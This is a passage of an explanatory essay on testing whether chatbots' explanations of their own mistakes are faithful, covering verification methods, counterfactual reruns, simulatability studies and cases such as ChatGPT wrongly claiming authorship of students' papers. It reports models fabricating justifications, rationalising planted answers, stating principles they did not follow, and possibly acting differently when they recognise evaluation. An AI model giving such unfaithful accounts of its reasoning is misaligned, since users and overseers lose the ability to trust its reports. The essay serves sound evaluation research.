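The case for checking claims separately goes back to two studies from 2023. In one, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new session, the researchers asked the same model about each false claim in its justifications. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

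Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The model commits to an answer and then makes false claims to support it, including some it would reject if asked about them separately. All the claims they checked were false, so a model that tended to say "no" would also have rejected most of them. Many newer models reason before they answer, which makes early commitment less likely. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models made far fewer errors, but most of the remaining wrong answers still contained snowballed claims.

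*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and then revises the draft. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in its own prompt, without the draft. In the paper's example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but the model answers "Chicago" when asked in a separate prompt where she was born.

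On 56 questions that asked for lists of people, 17% of the names that Llama 65B gave were correct when it did no checking, 29% with the joint version and 32% with the factored one. Most of the gain came from checking, and leaving out the draft added three percentage points. On a harder set of lists, the figures were 12%, 15% and 22%, so leaving out the draft mattered more. The procedure also removed some correct names, and on the easier set the average number of them per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

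### What later tests found

Recent models still repeat earlier errors within a conversation. In conversations about research questions, *HalluHard* (2026) counted how many incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, or 20%, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. These counts don't show whether a model repeated a reference because it had already given it or because it didn't know the right one, since it might give the same wrong reference in a fresh session too.

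Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how one unsupported claim affects the next in long answers from Qwen3 models. As the models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the chance of an unsupported claim directly after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. But earlier errors had a stronger effect in larger models. An unsupported claim made the next one 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. Some of this could reflect topics the model knows little about, although the pattern remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both kinds of claim.

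In a run of unsupported claims, semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first. If explanations behave similarly, regenerating them may be worst at catching the details that a chatbot adds to support a story it has already begun.

Separate questions can only help if the model can produce the right answer. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers about obscure facts, replaced the first false claim in each with the correct fact, and had the models continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different false claim reduced later errors about as much. When the researchers asked for each fact on its own, the models got only 2 of 111 right, so asking in a fresh session would have corrected few of these errors.

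*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit for Chain-of-Verification. The error rate fell only from 21.7% to 18.8% on questions about molecules, and it rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.0%, on questions about crystals. The researchers say this is because a model can't supply a reference value it lacks.

A fresh session can therefore check only some of the claims in a self-explanation. If the shop's chatbot says it confused a 30-day refund window with a 60-day exchange window, a new session that has the policy can confirm that both windows exist. But it can't look up whether the chatbot confused them, or remember that from training.

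### Pasting in the transcript

A new session can suggest a cause for the refund answer only if the prompt includes that answer. The shop's owner copies the conversation up to and including "60 days", leaves out the chatbot's explanation, and asks why the chatbot might have said that.

How much a fresh session changes depends on how the original conversation is sent. If the owner sends the complete text through a developer interface, with every message still assigned to its original author, this is the same as regenerating the answer. In an ordinary chat, the user pastes the transcript into a message, so the model receives it as quoted text, without any hidden reasoning, standing instructions or tool results that the user couldn't see.

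If the chatbot also blames the two windows in the new session, the visible text is enough to produce that explanation. The chatbot could have inferred it the same way in the original session, though the explanation may still be true.

A single mismatch means little because explanations vary between draws, so the owner should compare about ten from each session. Suppose eight of the ten original explanations cite a summer promotion and none of the new ones do. The owner checks the logs and finds an old page about the promotion that a search tool had returned but the pasted transcript didn't include. The owner adds the page and asks again. If about eight in ten new explanations now cite the promotion, the missing page accounts for the difference, and the original explanation could still be an inference. If none do, the difference might come from the original session's hidden reasoning, the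 new format or an update to the model. Only the hidden reasoning would suggest that the original chatbot had access to something about how it reached its answer.

Presenting the transcript as another chatbot's work also helps, because Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is less likely to stick with an answer attributed to another model.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model is better at finding errors in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and five errors were deliberately added to each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A perfect score is 100%.

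| Review | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session with only the finished piece | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session that also had the original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but not clearly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both, but the advantage over a single review was no longer clear after Song averaged over repeated runs and excluded one run whose records Song couldn't verify. The errors were planted, and finding an error is easier to score than explaining it. Still, the result gives the owner a reason to open a new session instead of asking for another review in the old one.

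If the owner gives the transcript to a different model and its explanation matches, that is not independent confirmation, because models share many errors. Changing the model may also lose useful information, since there is some evidence that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than another model's do.

### Self-reports in the same and in separate sessions

The most systematic comparison of the two arrangements concerns stated intentions, not explanations of past mistakes. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how they intended to behave, then measured their behaviour with four tasks, which covered honesty about confidence, sycophancy, risk-taking in a card game, and implicit bias. For the card game, the models rated statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully".

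In the same-session condition, the model could see its questionnaire answers while doing the task. In the separate-session condition, it did the task in a new conversation with the same settings but without those answers. The researchers varied settings such as temperature and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to get about 54 observations per model and task. They then calculated the correlation r between self-report and behaviour within each model. Their main measure was

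Δr = r(same session) − r(separate sessions)

A large positive Δr means the self-report predicted behaviour mainly while it remained in the context. The last column of the table shows how closely the behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | r, same session | r, separate sessions | Δr | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
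| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Only the differences for honesty and sycophancy were too large to attribute to chance. For sycophancy, the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared. The models' self-reports about it were fairly consistent between arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour wasn't. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the self-report in the conversation shaped the behaviour.

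For implicit bias, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was negative, and separating the sessions changed it little. When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers tended to be more stereotyped. A self-report can therefore have a stable relationship with behaviour and still mislead if taken at face value.

Averages over the tasks also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

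In the shop's case the order is reversed, because the chatbot makes the mistake first and explains it afterwards. In both cases, earlier text in a conversation can shape later text and make the two agree. If the shop's chatbot says it tends to confuse similar numbers and then confuses two more in the same chat, that statement may have contributed to the new mistake. The owner should test the claim in a new session that doesn't contain it.

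### When a new chat isn't isolated

In a consumer product, a new chat may not be isolated from the old one. The most direct link is a memory feature, which can save notes about a user or retrieve passages from old chats and add them to the new chat's context, sometimes without showing the user what it added. If a saved note includes the explanation that the chatbot had confused the two windows, a matching explanation in the new chat may just be copied from that note.

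Custom instructions, which a user writes once and the product adds to every chat, can also make explanations match. An instruction such as "always admit your mistakes" could produce the same confession in two otherwise separate sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave models one of 30 character descriptions. The descriptions made self-reports more consistent between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not restore the predictive link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

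Other changes are more likely to create mismatches. The developer may have updated the model since the old chat, or the product may send the new question to a different model. The operator may also have changed the system prompt. If the shop corrects its policy after a complaint, the chatbot might deny in a new session that there was ever a 60-day window, even though the old explanation was true.

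Before running the check, the user should turn off memory and custom instructions and note which model is answering. A temporary or private chat may still use memory or custom instructions, which the user can check on the product's current help page. A developer interface gives more control if the request specifies a fixed model version and doesn't link to a stored conversation.

A user can also test for leaks by mentioning an invented detail in the old chat, such as a parrot called Osric, and asking for the parrot's name in the new one. A correct answer reveals a leak, but even if the answer is wrong, the product may have saved other details.

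### Planting an answer the model didn't give

Even a well-isolated session doesn't show how readily a model explains an answer it had no reason to give. The owner can test this with a planted-answer control, which means attributing an answer to the model that it didn't choose and asking it why. For example, the owner edits a copy of the transcript so that the chatbot says "45 days", then asks for the reason. The chatbot might reply that it averaged the 30-day and 60-day windows. This would sound as plausible as the original explanation, but it can't describe how the chatbot reached 45 days, because the owner typed the number.

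Models also justify their own random choices. In the secret-choice experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, once a random draw had put one of the ten options into the conversation, the models stuck with it in about 99% of cases and gave explanations that fitted it.

The control resembles choice-blindness experiments on people. In one such experiment, described in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people each picked the better of two chatbot replies, and the researchers sometimes showed them the rejected reply as if they had picked it. The participants noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps. Of the 15 models that received a similar false claim about their choice, nine accepted it at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

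The models had an easier task than the people because their original choice and reasoning were still in the context. When the first reply contained only a label such as "A", DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept them, while six still rejected nearly all of them. A model that rejects a false claim may therefore only be rereading the conversation.

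A stricter control replaces the original answer, so that no earlier text contradicts the planted one. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) did this with small models and multiple-choice questions. A sentence before each question said that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then presented the expert's option as the model's answer, whether or not the model had chosen it, and asked for an explanation. The table shows how often the explanations mentioned the expert.

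| Model | Model had chosen the option | Model had not chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.84% | 1.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.12% | 16.70% |

In the two smaller models, explanations of real and planted answers almost never mentioned the expert, although the expert's opinion had caused many of the real answers. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert much more often when it had to defend an option it hadn't chosen, which Eftekharizadeh describes as the model voicing disagreement with the expert. The prompt ended with "Because" and the explanations were very short, which left little room to object. The two columns also contain different questions, because the models' answers determined which column each question fell into.

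Larger models will also justify actions that were wrong. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) had language models explain the actions of a program that adjusted electricity generation to demand. For each model, they selected 20 cases in which the program moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner had ranked a better option higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 of its 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19.

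With only 20 cases, the true rate for GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. These models are old, and the researchers didn't record exactly how they selected the cases. The prompt also asked why the program had chosen the action, which implied that there was a good reason. Because the models were explaining another system's actions, the result shows that they readily justify whatever the prompt presents, not that they fail to remember their own reasons.

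Models do sometimes disown text that was planted in their replies. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude usually said the planted word "bread" was an accident. But "bread" didn't fit that conversation, and "45 days" is similarly easy to reject because the number isn't in the shop's policy.

The owner can make the control fairer by planting a mistake as natural as the real one. In a conversation about exchanges where the chatbot correctly said "60 days", the owner changes the answer to "30 days" and asks for ten explanations. The chatbot never made this mistake, so if it blames confusion between the refund and exchange windows about as often as it did for the refund answer, that explanation is no evidence of real confusion.

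## Rerunning the task to see whether the stated reason holds

A counterfactual test compares a chatbot's explanation with what the chatbot does. The other four checks only compare explanations with one another, and those explanations could all be false. If the shop's chatbot said "60 days" because it confused the refund window with the exchange window, it should give that answer less often when the policy has no exchange window. The owner can test this without asking the chatbot for another explanation.

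### From one mistake to an error rate

The owner first measures how often the mistake happens without any edit by copying the conversation up to and including the customer's refund question and sending the copy 20 times. Suppose the chatbot says "60 days" in 7 of the 20 replies, so its base rate for this error is about 35%. The owner then deletes the 60-day exchange window from the policy, leaves everything else alone, and sends the new version 20 times. The chatbot now says "60 days" in 1 of the 20 replies.

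Fisher's exact test gives about a 4% chance of a gap at least this large if the deletion had no effect. That is fairly good evidence that the window contributed to the error.

The test needs a base rate, which is how often the chatbot answers correctly with the prompt unchanged. Here it answers correctly 65% of the time with the window still there, so deleting the window, asking once and getting "30 days" is weak evidence that the window caused the mistake. If the original mistake was rare, almost any edit will seem to fix it.

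Small samples can also mislead. Two errors in five runs against none in five looks like a drop from 40% to zero, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 44% of the time. Even 20 runs of each version can be too few to detect a real effect. If the true error rates were 35% and 5%, the test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 59% of the time, so a higher p-value wouldn't rule out the exchange window as the cause. Rare mistakes require far more runs. If the chatbot made the error once in 100 replies and the deletion prevented it completely, the owner would need about 600 runs of each version to expect six errors against none, the smallest such gap that would give a p-value below 0.05.

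The test measures how often the error occurs, but the customer asked about one answer. If deleting the window can prevent the error but never cause it, then about (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.35, or 86%, of the wrong answers depended on the window. The customer's answer probably did too, although the estimate is rough with so few runs.

In the earlier example, the chatbot cited the two windows in only five of ten regenerated explanations. An owner who rejected that explanation because the chatbot didn't give it consistently would have dismissed a real cause. The rival explanation, that the chatbot relied on an outdated policy from its training, now looks weaker, because that policy should have led it to answer "60 days" with or without the exchange window.

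The result still doesn't show that the chatbot had access to the cause. A counterfactual test checks only whether an explanation is accurate, and the chatbot could have guessed an accurate one from the policy.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Deleting the exchange window also removes the number 60 from the policy, shortens the text and leaves the refund window as the only period in it. Any of these changes might have reduced the errors. Changing the exchange window to 45 days is a more precise test. If the chatbot is taking the exchange period for the refund period, it should now sometimes say "45 days". If it learned "60 days" from other shops' policies, it should keep saying "60 days". The owner can also delete an unrelated sentence of about the same length to see whether any deletion reduces the errors.

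| Policy | Replies that say "60 days" | Replies that say "45 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exchange window deleted | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exchange window changed to 45 days | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Sentence about gift cards deleted | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The third row is the most informative because the explanation predicted a new mistake, and the chatbot made it.

Control edits matter because models often change their answers after edits that shouldn't affect them. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) graded edits from 0, for a paraphrase or another change that leaves the reasoning intact, to 3, for a change that clearly supports a different answer. They measured how often four small models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions. Grade-0 edits to the question often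 changed more than 20% of the answers.

Edits can also be too weak. When Le and colleagues graded edits that earlier researchers had made to models' written reasoning, more than half scored 0 or 1. A model that keeps its answer after such an edit may be behaving as its explanation implies. Le and colleagues suggest measuring how often answers change after strong edits, then subtracting how often they change after negligible ones. For Llama 3 8B on a set of science questions, strong edits to the question changed 84% of answers, and the difference was 68.5 percentage points.

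### When several causes are each enough

A single deletion can also miss a real cause, because another cause can still produce the mistake. Suppose another shop has the same two windows, but its chatbot makes the mistake far more often. A customer there writes, "I've got two months, haven't I?" The owner tests all four combinations of keeping or deleting the exchange window and the remark, and gets these results.

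| What the conversation contains | Replies that say "60 days" |
|---|---|
| The exchange window and the customer's remark | 18 of 20 |
| Only the exchange window | 17 of 20 |
| Only the customer's remark | 18 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 |

If either of two factors is enough to cause the chatbot's mistake, deleting just one makes almost no difference, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. The tester has to delete both at once to discover that they do. If the mistake instead requires both factors, deleting either one will fix it, and an explanation that names just one will pass the test even though it is incomplete.

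The number of runs grows quickly if the owner tests every combination of suspected causes. Five causes have 32 combinations, which at 20 runs each means 640 runs. Regenerated explanations and a second model's explanation, which come from the other checks, can help the owner decide where to begin by supplying possible causes to test, even if none of them is trustworthy alone.

### Asking the model which change would matter

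The owner had to work out what the chatbot's explanation implied and choose an edit. Researchers can avoid that step by asking the model for the edit. In an example from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), a model rejects a job applicant. The researchers ask it to change the CV by five words or fewer so that it would accept the applicant, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then give the edited CV to the same model in a new session, because in the old one the model might accept the applicant only to match the user's earlier request. If the model accepts in the new session, the explanation passes the check.

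Madsen and colleagues also had models either list the words that mattered most or black them out. A model passed if it could no longer answer without those words. They tested five versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on film reviews, two sets of reading questions, and a task that involves judging whether one statement follows from another.

The results depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B's edits reliably changed its answer only for film reviews. Its lists of important words were faithful only on one of the reading datasets and the task about statements. On film reviews, the most faithful kind of explanation was the edit for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral and the blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, so its failures weren't just due to one unlucky phrasing.

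Madsen and colleagues consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, because another prompt or another draw might have produced an explanation that passed. They also excluded every case where the model's original answer was wrong. This made sense for their purpose, but the study therefore didn't test explanations of mistakes, which are what the shop's owner cares about.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such checks measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine its inner workings. For example, Claude says it adds 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but it apparently uses another. If someone changed 59 to 58, the school method would still correctly predict Claude's answer, 94. A behavioural test can't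 distinguish between two methods that give the same answers.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to more than 85,000 answers, with about five explanations for each. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the rank correlation between each word's importance to the answer and its importance to the explanation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Explanations of the same answer can therefore differ a good deal in how closely they follow what drove it. Explanations of incorrect answers scored about as well as explanations of correct ones.

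Larger models are much better at proposing edits that change their own answers. Kalyvas and colleagues found that each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, the rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% in the Qwen family.

But passing this check doesn't require much self-knowledge. A model that turns "dull" into "engaging" will probably change the verdict of any competent reader, including itself. Madsen and colleagues similarly note that a model could pass by imitating people well both when classifying a text and when editing one. To test for self-knowledge, researchers would need to compare the model's own explanations with another model's.

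### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes that comparison. The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain test results has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a related question, such as one about a patient of a different age. It guessed once with the explanation and once without.

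The researchers took 7,000 pairs of related questions from seven datasets. Five covered health, income or employment, one covered bank marketing, and one covered moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. The questions came from real records, and those in a pair typically differed in one or two details, so the researchers didn't have to invent unnatural edits.

If A₁ is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation and A₀ its accuracy without, the normalized simulatability gain is

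NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it makes predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 72.5% to 82.05%, so

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) ≈ 0.35

All 18 models' explanations helped overall, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations were misleading on the moral dilemmas, with a gain of −30.4%. Larger Qwen models had larger gains, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

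Some of the benefit may come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they predicted that the answer would change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, and explanations cut this error rate roughly in half. The two strongest predictors made this error less often and gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. By the formula, the two strongest gained about 23% and the others 33% to 36%.

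To see whether self-knowledge mattered, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family. The table shows the gain in each case.

| Model family | With its own explanation | With another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
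| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance. But another model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on a model explaining itself.

The remaining advantage could come from something other than introspection. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. Some models could also draw on their written reasoning, although Gemma 3, which doesn't produce any, had an advantage too. The comparison also used explanations that other models had given for their own answers. A model that was trying to explain another model's answer, perhaps after studying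 many of that model's earlier answers, might do better.

Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations from each model listed were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to its stated principle. Mayne and colleagues call this "egregious unfaithfulness" in their summary.

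Random variation in a model's answers also limits how well anyone can predict them, even if its explanations are faithful. The researchers estimated that a predictor that knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer to every question would still reach a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains some, but less than half, of the shortfall. They add that a faithful explanation should mention this uncertainty, but they never saw one that did. To meet that standard, the shop's chatbot would need to say that it gives the wrong refund period about a third of the time.

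These results reasonably support using self-explanations to choose what to test. They give weaker support for trusting a particular explanation, because the gain is an average and the questions offered only two options.

### Factors that models cite and factors that move them

A model explaining its decision can mention a factor that made little difference and leave out one that mattered. Tafveez (2026) tested this in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, where models decided whether to inspect a safety report before launching a system, for instance in healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. Inspecting the report could also reduce the score, so the models sometimes skipped it. They explained each decision in a few sentences.

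Tafveez then took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one factor and reran them. The table gives the range across GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, except for the probability row, which shows only Sonnet.

| Edit | Cases in which the model now inspected | New explanations that mentioned the edited factor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
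| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A problem becomes more likely (Sonnet 4.6) | 30% | 92–97% |
| The prompt mentions a specific report instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |

Sonnet nearly always mentioned the higher probability, but seldom changed its decision because of it. Mentioning a specific report changed about half or more of the decisions, but many explanations left the report out. An investigator who tested only the factors that a model cited would often miss the report's effect.

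The mismatch for probability doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were wrong, since a model can correctly say that it considered the higher probability and still decide that inspection costs too much. A changed number is also easier to mention than a change in how the prompt describes the records, as Tafveez points out. Tafveez chose cases where the edits could plausibly matter rather than sampling at random, so the percentages show that a factor can change a decision, but not how often it usually does.

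The edits also had the problem that the shop's owner faced. The most severe version introduced bias against a protected group, which added legal exposure as well as greater harm. In the last row, changing how the prompt presented the evidence also required new wording for the probability and severity, so the mention of a report may not be the only cause of the effect.

### Testing agents that can't safely repeat the task

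An agent can't delete the same live file 20 times. But if the software saved everything the agent had read before the deletion, an engineer can resend that text and count how often the agent proposes the command, without running it. Changing one detail in the saved text serves the same purpose as changing the shop's policy. This tests only one step. If the agent chooses a different command, the saved record has no result for it, so the engineer needs a working copy of the system to see what happens next.

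In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) run agents in isolated software environments and test suspected causes of their mistakes on new tasks. Suppose an agent computes a total from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the required report. A language model examines the record and proposes a cause, such as a tendency to stop once the calculation is done. The system then builds related tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, for example by asking for a database query and a different kind of file. If the agent is tested on at least three such tasks and makes the same mistake in at least two-thirds of them, the system classifies the cause as a recurring behaviour.

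The researchers tested 119 of the 239 proposed explanations, but 25 of those had too few tests to classify. Of the other 94, 20 described a mistake that met the standard for a recurring behaviour, 26 described one that recurred less often, and 48, about half, described one that didn't recur in any new task. Those 48 explanations could still be right about the original failure, because the cause might be peculiar to that task.

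This method complements deletion. Removing the exchange window tests whether the shop's chatbot needs it to make the mistake in this conversation, and running a related task tests whether the same kind of mistake turns up elsewhere. To show that the suspected trigger matters, an investigator would also need to run tasks without it, because the agent might forget to save files whether or not the trigger is present.

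Building these tasks is harder than editing a paragraph of a policy. Over 1,451 attempts, automatic checks rejected 349 proposed tasks, and a reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the work. In this study, a separate model, not the agent, explained each failure after reading the record of it, so the results don't measure how well agents explain themselves. But the same tests would work on an agent's own explanation.

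An isolated copy may also lack something that contributed to the original failure, such as another user's activity or a slow connection. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports occasional signs that models knew they were being evaluated, even in simple question-and-answer tasks.

### Training a model to match its explanations

Developers can also train a model using how well its explanations match its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a model describes in one session how it handles a type of request, and responds to an actual request of that type in another. A program or a language model scores how well the description fits the response. Training can then change the descriptions to match the behaviour, the behaviour to match the descriptions, or both.

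In the first experiment, a model learned to imitate the flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For some coins it also learned to state that chance, while for others it saw only the flips. Pres and colleagues then rewarded it for descriptions that fitted its own simulated flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the match between its descriptions and its flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the model hadn't memorised descriptions of these coins, the training seems to have strengthened a more general link between what it did and what it reported.

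The second experiment was about rules for which requests the model would refuse. Training the model's descriptions of these rules raised their normalized simulatability gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Training its behaviour instead cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but left the gain at −0.29, because the descriptions were still too vague for another model to predict refusals from them.

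Without safeguards, the model often settled on the rule "be safe", which fitted nearly anything it did. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions and having several judges with different ethical views score each rule, since a vague rule was more likely to divide them. The training also needed requests that the model would sometimes refuse. Qwen3 8B complied so often that there were few refusals to test its rules against.

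Such training could help a model pass counterfactual tests without giving it better access to the cause of a particular mistake. Suppose a developer runs tests like the shop owner's on thousands of errors and rewards the explanations that pass. The chatbot might learn that when it gives a wrong number, the cause is usually another number in the text. Its explanations would then be right more often, which would help the shop owner, but it would still be inferring the cause from the text.

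Training behaviour to match explanations carries a different risk. If a chatbot regularly claims that it confuses similar numbers, and the developer rewards it for acting as it claims, the training could make this confusion more likely. The explanation would then pass a later test because the training had made it true. Pres and colleagues did not observe this problem. They trained on rules about refusing requests, where the developer can choose rules worth following, but the problem could arise if the method were extended to other behaviour.

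Admoni and colleagues trained models to give explanations that depended on the same words as their answers. The models' improvement carried over to other sets of questions, but not to a different method of measuring which words mattered. A developer who trains a model with one kind of edit should therefore test it with another.

Even then, better scores could come from better guesses. To detect better access, researchers would need pairs of mistakes that look identical in the text but have different causes inside the model. Afendulev and colleagues did something similar when they kept the question and answer the same and copied the model's stored state from one run to another. If the explanation matches a hidden cause that the text doesn't reveal, inference from the text can't account for the match.

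## What happened when users and investigators tried these checks

### Two claims of authorship for every paper

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, an agricultural sciences instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce, suspected that his students had used ChatGPT for their final assignments. According to Inside Higher Ed, he pasted their writing into ChatGPT and asked whether the chatbot had written it. NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Mumm said he tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT claimed to have written all of them. He told the class that everyone would get an "X", meaning incomplete, and that those he found guilty would get a zero.

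His email spread on Reddit and the students protested. Mumm later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). Texas A&M University-Commerce said in a statement that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the accusations. Mumm went through the assignments with the students individually. By the time of the statement, the process had cleared several students, one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment.

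ChatGPT was reporting on its own past conduct, as it did when it apologised for the giraffe advice, and it had just as little evidence. Its context contained a student's paper and a question, but no record of what it had written for other people. Mumm couldn't supply that record by asking twice, in the same chat or a new one.

Suppose ChatGPT had written a quarter of the papers, and claimed to have written all of those plus 95% of the papers students wrote themselves. One "yes" would raise the chance that it wrote a given paper from 25% to 26%. A second "yes" would raise it to 27%, even if the two answers were independent. The main problem is the high rate of false claims, which repeating the question doesn't reveal.

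Mumm could have tested ChatGPT's claims by pasting in papers it couldn't have written, such as assignments from before its release in November 2022, as in the planted-answer control. If ChatGPT had claimed those too, its claims about the new papers would have been no evidence of cheating. It claimed every student's paper, which was already a warning, because an answer that never changes can't separate students who cheated from those who didn't. It may have been right about the student who confessed, but only because it gave the same answer for everyone.

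### Eight answers about a model's name

Repeated asking was more useful in December 2024, when users noticed that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes said it was ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer tried to reproduce this. In eight responses, the model called itself ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek-V3 three times, according to his post, which Neowin quoted in *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*.

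The disagreement alone showed that the model's statements about its identity were unreliable, but not which name was right. A majority vote would have picked the wrong one. People knew the right one only because DeepSeek had released the model under its own name.

A user who asked twice could easily have missed the problem. If five-eighths of the model's answers are "ChatGPT" and the rest are "DeepSeek-V3", two answers will both be "ChatGPT" about 39% of the time and both be "DeepSeek-V3" about 14% of the time. So more than half of such users would have seen matching answers, most of them false. These figures are rough because, with only eight draws, the true rate of "ChatGPT" answers could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%.

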